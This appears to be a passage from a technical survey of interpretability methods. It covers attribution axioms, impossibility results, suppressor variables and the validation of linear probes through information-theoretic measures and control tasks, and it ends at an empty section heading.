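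The study is also the source of the often-repeated claim that 86% of practitioners resolve conflicts with arbitrary heuristics or don't know how to resolve them. That percentage is based on the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two proposed measuring fidelity to the model.

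### Axioms and the methods that satisfy them

One way to choose between methods is to list the properties, called axioms, that a sound method should have. The table lists the main axioms, most of them from Sundararajan and colleagues, along with a method that violates each one.

| Axiom | Requirement | Broken by |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) | Plain gradient |
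| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero | Plain gradient |
| Dummy | A feature on which the function does not depend scores zero | Conditional Shapley values |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Linearity | The scores for a·f + b·g are a times the scores for f plus b times those for g | Gradient maps that drop the sign |
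| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values in the input, and in the reference, get equal scores | Swapping features in one fixed order |

Integrated gradients satisfies all six, and so do Shapley values with a fixed reference. The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance, because a derivative depends only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the output score back through the network one layer at a time. They replace derivatives with differences between the input and a reference, so they can give nonzero scores where the gradient is zero. But the chain rule doesn't hold for such differences, so these methods can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, fails sensitivity much as the plain gradient does.

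Two methods satisfy every axiom in the table, so these axioms can't determine which is better. Sundararajan and colleagues knew this and made two narrower claims, both of which needed correction. The first was that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. A path method adds up gradients along a route, not necessarily straight, from the reference to the input. The second claim was that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

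Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the first step to a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so attribution has to allow negative scores, and the four axioms then also allow routes that double back. For example, a route for x₁·x₂ from the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) can go once anticlockwise around the unit square, then along the bottom edge and up the right side. Adding up the gradients along this route gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. These scores satisfy all four axioms, even though raising x₁ never lowers the product anywhere in the square.

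Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with an axiom that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from their reference values towards their input values. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are those that average attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Shapley values are such an average, and integrated gradients uses a single path.

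The second step has a gap because symmetry applies only where interchangeable features have equal values, so a route can be straight in those cases and curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close this gap by also requiring, like Sundararajan and Najmi, that a change of units not change the scores. They give several other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, one of which specifies how to divide credit among the variables in a product of powers. For example, if the reference is (0, 0), the input is (2, 2) and the function is x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, then x₁ must get 100/101 of the output, whereas Shapley values would give each variable half.

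These theorems are correct, but the axiom that finally excludes Shapley values comes close to describing what integrated gradients does. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best method is unlikely, and they treat the extra axioms as descriptions of when integrated gradients is preferable.

### What complete and linear scores can't tell a user

People who read an attribution score often want to know what would happen if the feature changed. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any complete and linear method "can provably fail to improve on random guessing for inferring model behaviour".

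The theorem fixes an input x, a feature j and a distance δ. The user has two hypotheses about how the output behaves while feature j stays within δ of its present value, for instance that it rises with j or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and must decide, with a coin toss if need be. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, for whichever model makes this least likely. Sensitivity (here a statistical term, not the axiom) is the corresponding probability of correctly switching to the second. The theorem states that

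specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the setting. First, feature j must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the reference (or some of the references, if there are many) must lie outside the interval of width 2δ. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that follow either hypothesis inside the interval and consist of a few straight pieces outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition. The theorem defines linearity slightly differently, requiring that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Conditional Shapley values break this rule, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

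The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Suppose the output depends only on feature j, through a function u. By linearity, j's score is what it would be if u were the whole model. By completeness, that score is u(x_j) − u(x′_j), where x_j is the input value and x′_j is the reference value, so it depends on u at only two points. Suppose the input is 1 and the reference is 0. The function u(t) = t gives a score of 1 and rises around the input. A function that climbs from 0 to 1.5 at t = 0.5, then falls steadily through 1 at t = 1, gives the same score but falls around the input. One can produce any score with any local behaviour by adjusting u outside a small interval around the input.

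This theorem is about what a user can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Such methods exist, and integrated gradients is one of them. Later papers often summarise the theorem loosely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings, both present it as a proof that no method can satisfy a set of reasonable requirements.

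It is also a worst-case result, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attribution scores predicted the direction of the change and whether they identified the features with large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image tests used individual pixels, so they are weak evidence about maps that people read by region.

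Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case if each rule is either applied or dropped, because it requires a feature with more than a few values. The inference is still unsafe, because a rule's effects can average out to zero when it helps alongside some rules and harms alongside others.

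The theorem leaves several options open. If the model is linear, common attribution methods identify its behaviour correctly. For small enough changes, the plain gradient is reliable, even though it fails two of the axioms in the table. For larger changes, the user can alter the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether 10 watermark pixels affect it, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

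*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features are nearly copies of each other, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models can rely on either feature, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from model to model. Complete here means that every feature is ranked, not that the scores add up.

### A feature that only cancels noise

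Suppose a model predicts a signal s from two measurements, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise unrelated to s. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. So x₂ gets a weight equal in size to that of x₁, although it contains no information about s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. The example goes back to 2014 work on brain imaging by Stefan Haufe and others. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for that.

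If s = 2 and n = 3, the measurements are 5 and 3. With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients and fixed-reference Shapley values both give x₁ a score of 5 and x₂ a score of −3. Conditional Shapley values don't remove the problem. If s and n follow the same distribution with mean zero, the expected output is 2.5 given x₁ alone, 0 given x₂ alone, and 2 given both. Adding x₂ therefore changes the expected output by 0 or −0.5, depending on the order, so its score is the average, −0.25.

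Haufe and colleagues regard such scores as misleading. They argue that a non-zero score should imply a statistical association between the feature and the target, because users assume it does. After seeing such a score for age, a doctor might reject a sound model for relying on age, or a scientist might announce age as a risk factor. A high score for a protected attribute such as gender may only mean that the model removes that attribute's influence from another measurement. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same definition of importance but calls it tentative.

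The opposing view is that the score correctly describes the function. If x₂ changes from 0 to 3 while x₁ stays at 5, the output falls from 5 to 2. The sensitivity axiom therefore requires a non-zero score for x₂, but Haufe's criterion rules one out, so no method can satisfy both. Suppressors also improve predictions, which *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* lists among the reasons for keeping them in a regression. If s and n have the same variance, the best linear prediction of s without x₂ is x₁/2, and its average squared error is half that variance, compared with zero for the full model.

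Haufe and colleagues reply that the example makes it unclear what "using a feature" means. If the noise itself rises by 1, both measurements rise by 1 and the output doesn't change. But if the sensor for x₂ fails and returns 0, the output jumps from 2 to 5. An engineer checking for such failures needs the score of −3, which is an error only if someone reads it as a statement about the data. A scientist looking for correlates of s needs a different measure, such as the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which is zero for x₂. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses this covariance to interpret predictions from brain scans.

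### Small changes to the input

A single method can also produce very different maps for two nearly identical inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments in which minor changes to an input had this effect, and others in which researchers designed the change to alter the map at will while the prediction stayed the same. Lundstrom and colleagues show that for a common class of functions, there may be no fixed limit on how fast integrated gradients scores change with the input.

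For the function min(x₁, x₂) with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients can score the features of two nearly identical inputs very differently. At (1, 1.01), it gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. At (1.01, 1), the scores are reversed, though the output is 1 in both cases.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats manipulated maps as a sign that the evidence doesn't determine a unique explanation. The min example gives some reason for caution about that interpretation. At (1, 1.01), a small increase in x₁ raises the output and a small increase in x₂ does nothing, while at (1.01, 1) the reverse is true. So the jump in the scores reflects a real change in the function's local behavior, even though the output is the same. Shapley values stay at 1/2 each, so they are more stable but don't show this change. To blame the method for an unstable map, a researcher would have to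 show that the network behaves similarly near both inputs.

### Different questions, and what agreement would prove

Some researchers reply that attribution methods only seem to conflict, because each measures something different. This explains many of the cases above. In the model 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while integrated gradients measures the contribution of the feature's change from its reference value. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods fill in absent features, such as by drawing values independently of the other features or conditional on them, and to how they divide joint effects among features.

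The reply doesn't justify the way people use the methods, though. Running several methods as a check makes sense only if they measure the same thing. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that they often don't, and concludes that calling a model's explanations stable without naming the method means little, just like claiming statistical significance without naming the test. Some differences in settings also don't matter to most users. If a map changes because the researcher hid larger squares of the image, each map may be correct for its own square size, but few users care about a particular size. Bilodeau's theorem also shows that a method can correctly measure what it is defined to measure and still be useless for answering the user's question.

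Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. In the proof of Bilodeau's theorem, all complete and linear methods give the same score to the rising function and to the falling one, so a user can't tell from the score which way the output will move, even though the methods agree perfectly. In the suppressor example, gradient times input, integrated gradients and fixed-reference Shapley values all give 5 and −3, so a user who takes −3 as a sign of association gets the same wrong idea from all three. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also describes a way for developers to control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a model, which means they can produce agreement on purpose.

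When methods that handle interactions differently agree, the choice between them matters little for that input and reference. They can agree because the function is close to linear there. Testing whether the scores match what the model does requires changing something and measuring the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as combinations of many features, with only a few active at a time. SHAP's rankings did not match the measured effects. When an edit inserted a sentiment signal, SHAP recovered the relevant features with an AUROC of 0.792. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For edits that deleted a signal, the AUROC was 0.520 and 0.509, although a separate readout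 registered the deletion correctly in 77% of pairs. The paper suggests that a deletion spreads over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

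## What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe's score looks more solid than an attribution score because researchers can check every prediction against a known label. Researchers disagree about whether a high accuracy reflects the network's activations or the probe's own ability to learn the task, though few doubt the reported accuracies themselves.

### Mutual information

The entropy H(Z) of a property Z is the uncertainty about its value, in bits, before anyone looks at the activation. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between Z and the activation R is the amount by which knowing R reduces that uncertainty on average:

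I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R).

Suppose each activation makes one of the two labels 90% likely. The remaining uncertainty H(Z | R) is about 0.47 bits, so the activation carries about 0.53 bits of information about the label.

Processing can't increase the information R carries about Z. For any function c, the data-processing inequality says that I(Z; c(R)) ≤ I(Z; R), because anyone who has R can compute c(R) and predict Z from that. A network computes each layer from the one before, so no layer holds more information about a text's tense or sentiment than the text itself.

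In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. A probe gives each label a probability, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct label. Cross-entropy can be lower than H(Z | R) only by luck in a small test set, so subtracting it from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. In the example, a probe that always ranks the more likely label first but gives it only 70% has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits, so the estimate is 0.36 bits instead of 0.53. Its accuracy is still 90%, because accuracy depends only on which label the probe ranks first.

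The bound gets tighter as the probe's predictions improve, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best probe one can train, however complex. The usual advice was to use a simple probe, because many researchers worried that a powerful one might learn the task by itself and reveal little about what the network encodes. Pimentel and colleagues call the distinction between learning the task and revealing what the network encodes a false dichotomy, since a probe can learn to predict a property from activations only if the activations carry information about it.

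### What a perfect probe could recover

Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of this argument. If no two sentences ever produce the same activations, then some function, perhaps a very complicated one, maps the activations back to the sentence. The data-processing inequality then applies in both directions, so the activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. A strong enough probe could recover whatever the sentence determines. Asking whether a layer contains parts of speech is therefore nearly pointless, because the answer is yes before anyone runs an experiment. We could learn about language from a perfect probe, but we would learn nothing about the network.

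In 2020 the uniqueness of activations was a plausible assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved it for decoder-only transformers such as GPT, in which each activation depends only on the text up to that point. The proof treats the squared distance between two different texts' final activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights gives the two texts different activations. Random starting weights therefore give them the same activation with probability zero, and ordinary gradient training keeps that probability at zero. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two texts had the same activation.

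The proof doesn't hold when two words have identical vectors, which makes them indistinguishable, or when deliberate rounding of a network's numbers merges activations. It also doesn't cover BERT, the model in Pimentel's experiments, which reads text in both directions. But since the proof holds for random weights, even an untrained decoder-only network keeps all the information in its input.

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm for recovering the text from one layer's activations at every position. It tries each vocabulary item as the first word until the resulting activation matches the observed one, then does the same for each later word. A "probe" could run this algorithm and pass the recovered text to an ordinary part-of-speech tagger. It would be as accurate as the tagger at every layer, but it would need a copy of the network. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026),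 a study of the same problem, treats computing the text efficiently as the difficulty, since the activations already determine the text.

Real probes are far from perfect. For parts of speech in 11 languages, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. They trained 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and kept the best. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 given BERT's activations and to 0.39 given the fastText vectors. In six languages, however, the estimated information was slightly lower for BERT than for fastText. If BERT's activations are unique, each one determines the word and therefore its fastText vector, so they must contain at least as much information as the fastText vectors. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to limited training data. Their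 estimates evidently depended on how easily a probe could learn from each representation, and they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

### Simple probes, strong probes and curves

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) quotes a common argument for linear probes from Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. A deep classifier has to end with activations that a linear classifier can use, so a linear probe tests for information in a form the network needs at the end. The objection is that most networks aren't trained to make grammar linearly readable, so there is little reason to expect that it will be.

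Pimentel and colleagues also show that simplicity can't be the only aim in choosing a probe. They limited the size of the probe's weights and compared BERT with codes that only identify each word. Under the tightest limits, the word codes gave the best part-of-speech accuracy in all five languages tested. A researcher who insisted on the simplest probes would conclude that the word codes encode more grammar than BERT does. The word codes do well because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. In English, a lookup table built from the training labels was right 86% of the time.

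Their alternative is to train many probes, plot the best accuracy at each level of complexity, and compare the curves or the areas under them. On parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText vectors and word codes still beat BERT at every level when complexity was measured by the size of the probe's weights. BERT did better on a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. In English, the area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for word codes. In Marathi, however, fastText stayed slightly ahead.

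A researcher who plots a curve doesn't have to pick one probe, but still has to pick a measure of complexity. For the harder task, Pimentel and colleagues measured how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels, which is a different property from the size of its weights. They accept that the choice of measure affects how much grammar one finds in a network. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which complex probes scored higher than simple ones but produced the same ranking of representations, though he adds that other measures, such as selectivity, can reverse the ranking.

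### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one number. In its setup, Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost none. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so a fair count has to include the bits needed to get him one.

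The online code handles this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the type of probe, its training procedure and the random seed. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. With labels z, activations r and S blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

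L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(z_{t_i+1}, …, z_{t_{i+1}} | r_{t_i+1}, …, r_{t_{i+1}}),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. Nobody actually sends a message. The researcher trains the probe on growing portions of the data and adds up its losses on the portions that follow.

In this example with invented numbers, probes on two layers, A and B, each predict the same 1,000 binary labels in blocks that end at labels 100, 500 and 1,000.

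| Labels | Cost with layer A | Cost with layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 101–500 | 400 × 0.3 = 120 bits | 400 × 0.8 = 320 bits |
| 501–1,000 | 500 × 0.3 = 150 bits | 500 × 0.3 = 150 bits |
| Total | 370 bits | 570 bits |

After training on 500 labels, the two probes predict equally well, so a test at that point would show no difference between the layers. The 200 extra bits for layer B come from the examples its probe needed before it could predict well. Voita and Titov subtract the bits that a fully trained probe would need for the labels from the total, and interpret the remainder as the bits needed to describe the probe itself. If a fully trained probe would need 0.3 bits for each of the 1,000 labels, or 300 bits in all, the remainder is 70 bits for layer A and 270 for layer B.

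These totals depend on the amount of data. With another 9,000 labels at 0.3 bits each, they become 3,070 and 3,270 bits, and layer B's total goes from 54% larger to only 7% larger. Code lengths can therefore be compared only when they use the same labels and the same blocks.

Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. The weights take more bits to send the further they have to move from a distribution fixed in advance, and fewer if the probe works with imprecise values. The two codes gave similar results.

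Voita and Titov tested accuracy and description length on ELMo, an older language model with one layer of fixed word vectors (layer 0) and two layers that take context into account. At layer 0, a probe correctly labelled 93.7% of real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% of random tags that stayed the same for every occurrence of a word. Description length, measured with the online code, favoured the real tags, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Voita and Titov conclude that description length is correct here and accuracy is not, which goes a little too far. More of the random tags can be recovered from layer 0, because a random tag depends only on the word, which the fixed vector identifies, whereas a real tag sometimes depends on the sentence. The real tags have a shorter description length because they are easier to learn.

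Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The accuracies for layers 1 and 2 were 97.48% and 97.31% with one random seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another, so which layer scored higher depended on the seed. The two layers' code lengths stayed well apart, at 96,000 and 115,000 bits in the default run.

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that anyone can favour one probe over another by choosing which distribution to fix in advance. The online code has no such distribution, but it still depends on the type of probe and how it learns. Voita and Titov report stable results across ten probe settings, though every probe was a neural network with one or two hidden layers.

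### Usable information

An encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the plain text, yet it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue that information should be relative to an observer. They fix a set V of predictors that the observer may use, and define

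H_V(Z | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[r](z) that any predictor f in V can achieve,

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R),

where f[r](z) is the probability that f gives to the correct label z after seeing r, and H_V(Z) is the lowest average without seeing r. If V contains every possible function, I_V is mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is the information that a linear probe can use.

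Suppose an activation holds two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the property Z is 1 exactly when they differ. Together, a and b determine Z, so the mutual information between the activation and Z is 1 bit. But the best linear probe assigns each label a probability of 50% on every input, so the linearly usable information is 0. Now suppose the next layer keeps a and b and also computes their product ab. Since Z = a + b − 2ab, a weighted sum gives Z exactly, and the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

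Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, because computing a feature creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. *Data Checklist*'s description is more accurate, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still holds.

The same framework can score single examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that such a score can be negative when the predictor would have done better by ignoring the input.

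In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this theory to answer Pimentel's argument. They accept that a sentence and its activations have the same mutual information with a property, and conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. They see the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, which the researcher should state openly. However, usable information doesn't account for how much training data a probe needs. In the two-layer example, A and B both have 0.7 bits of usable information per label if the lowest loss any permitted probe can reach on each is 0.3 bits.

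### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often subtract the score of a probe on a simpler representation B, as with the emotion probe's margin of 9 points over the input embeddings. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this penalises a layer for lacking information that B already provides. For example, 100 words might each have one of two equally common tags. The word alone determines the tag in 90 cases, and the layer encodes the tag only in the other 10. A probe on the words gets those 90 right and guesses 5 of the rest correctly, for 95%. A probe on the layer gets its 10 right and guesses 45 of the rest correctly, for 55%. Subtraction gives the layer −40 points, even though it encodes the tag in every case where the word doesn't determine it.

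Conditional probing gives B to both probes. One sees B together with the layer's activation R, and the other sees B with zeros in place of R:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

In the example, the first probe can get all 100 tags right and the second gets 95, so the layer adds 5 percentage points. If one measures performance by cross-entropy, the difference between the two probes estimates the conditional usable information I_V(R → Z | B).

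Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo, using linear probes and the fixed word vectors as B. The results are in bits.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
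| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The gap between the layers for parts of speech was half as large under conditional probing. The change was clearer in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with 12 layers above its word vectors. Under subtraction, part-of-speech information appeared to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already present in the word vectors decays, while the rest persists into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the trend across layers was the same under both methods.

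Small differences in the table may be due to estimation error. In theory, the conditional figure can't be lower than the subtracted one, because an extra input can't make the best possible probe worse. For sentiment at layer 1, it is lower by 0.01 bits, so the estimation error is at least that large, and several of the other differences are no larger.

The amount a layer adds also depends on the choice of B. For example, the figures below give the linearly usable information that the product ab adds about whether a and b differ.

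| Baseline B | Information that ab adds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 bits |
| a and b | 1 bit |
| a, b and ab | 0 bits |

ab is a mediocre clue when the baseline is empty, but when the baseline includes a and b, it supplies the missing term in the weighted sum. A probe without limits would give 0 bits in the second row too, because it could compute ab from a and b. In a real network, word vectors are a suitable baseline for measuring what context contributes, and the previous layer is suitable for measuring what one more layer of processing contributes. A layer can add a lot of information beyond the word vectors but almost none beyond the previous layer.

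### Reading the probe's weights

A linear probe's weight vector w has to both detect the property and cancel whatever else varies in the activations. It can therefore differ from the direction in which the network represents the property, although many researchers interpret it as that direction.

If the activation is r = s·a + n·b, where s is the value of the property, n is an unrelated quantity, and a and b are now the directions in which the network represents them, then the probe's output w·r equals s only when w·a = 1 and w·b = 0. The weights w must therefore be at right angles to b, so they can point along a only if a is also at right angles to b. With a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1), the activation is (s + n, n), as in the earlier example of a suppressor variable, and the weights are (1, −1), which point 45 degrees away from a.

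Brain-imaging researchers have dealt with this problem for years. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between the weights that extract a signal and the pattern that shows where the signal appears.

The usual correction again relies on the covariance of each measurement with the model's output. In the form that *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies to magnetic recordings of brain activity, it turns the weights W into a pattern

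A = Σ_x W Σ_s⁻¹,

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the recordings and Σ_s is that of the target. In the two-number example, suppose that s and n are uncorrelated and both have a variance of 1. The rows of Σ_x are then (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is the direction a.

The correction can introduce a different error. If positive reviews in a dataset also tend to be longer, the pattern for sentiment will include some of the direction for length. The pattern shows what varies with the property in that dataset, and the network may use only part of it. Also, when an activation holds more numbers than there are training examples, many weight vectors fit the training data equally well, and the penalty on large weights determines which one the probe ends up with.

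A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the property is absent. For example, a linear probe given only a and b extracts 0 bits about whether they differ, although a and b determine the answer. *Pareto Probing* cites a real nonlinear encoding in BERT, whose activations for a word's position in the sentence often lie on a spiral. Huang and Chang's image network used information in patches that their linear probe read poorly.

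The failure can also come from the way the researcher collected the activations. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average input embedding, so no probe on that average could recover who bit whom. Too little data has a similar effect. After 100 labels, the probe on layer B still needed 0.8 bits per label, so layer B looked nearly uninformative. After 400 more labels, it needed only 0.3.

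A failed linear probe supports only the claim that a linear probe can't easily read the property from those activations with that much data. This claim is more convincing if the same kind of probe, with the same amount of data, succeeds on another property of similar difficulty, and if the failed probe's accuracy doesn't improve with more examples. The claim matters in practice when whatever reads the activations next is also linear.

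## Testing probes against random networks and shuffled labels

A successful probe needs checking as much as a failed one. When a probe predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy, the network may have learned some grammar, or its activations may only identify each word, which would let the probe memorise each word's usual tag. To tell these cases apart, researchers repeat the analysis with random labels or random network weights and measure how much the accuracy drops.

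### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how well a probe can memorise. The method has four steps for part-of-speech tags.

1. Draw one of the 45 possible tags at random for every distinct word in the corpus, choosing common tags more often.
2. Give every occurrence of a word the same random tag, whatever the sentence. "Run" might become an adverb in both "a long run" and "they run".
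3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations, with the random tags as labels.
4. Subtract its held-out accuracy on the random tags from the original probe's held-out accuracy on the real ones.

Hewitt and Liang call the random labelling a "control task" and the difference "selectivity". The random tags carry no information about grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. For words that never occur in the training sentences, it can do no better than chance. The random tags in Voita and Titov's ELMo experiment were made the same way.

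A control task differs from shuffling the labels of individual examples. Shuffling removes any link between a text and its label, so even a probe that memorises the whole training set scores near chance on new texts. We would therefore expect a score like the emotion probe's 10.6% with shuffled labels from a probe of any strength. This is the score the procedure returns when the labels mean nothing, and we can't use it to tell whether the probe learned the task by itself.

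In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) use shuffled labels for that second purpose. They trained linear probes to detect ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in short texts. To check that the probes were not themselves learning the concepts, they randomised the training labels and tested on the real ones. Any probe trained this way would lose accuracy, so a drop can't settle the question. In a more informative check, they compressed the activations before training and still got good accuracy from probes with fewer than 80 weights, which leaves little room for memorising thousands of texts.

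Hewitt and Liang tested their control tasks on the first context-sensitive layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 training sentences. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech and the word it depends on in the sentence. The control task for dependency randomly assigns each distinct word to point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The bilinear probe in the table is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words.

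| Task and probe | Real labels | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

Replacing the linear probe with one that has a large hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on real part-of-speech tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on real tags may come from the probe's greater capacity rather than from additional information in the activations. Ten hidden units do almost as well as a thousand on this task, so most of that capacity is unnecessary. On real dependencies, the larger probe is 3.3 points more accurate than a bilinear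 one, so a bilinear probe may miss some information about sentence structure.

They also tried six ways of restricting the probes. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it didn't reliably make the larger probes more selective. Small hidden layers and penalties on large weights made them more selective at the right settings. Training on fewer sentences also helped for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary word-tag pairs.

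Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe got the real tags by memorising. In the English data of *Pareto Probing*, a lookup table of words and tags was only 86% accurate, well below the 97% here. Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task, but the probe also needs activations that identify the word. A high control score therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily it can read word identity from the layer.

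The less selective probes made some characteristic mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", they often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang guess that a probe with a hidden layer can combine two separate clues, the final "s" and the word's status as a name, even though the network itself may not have combined them.

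### Untrained networks

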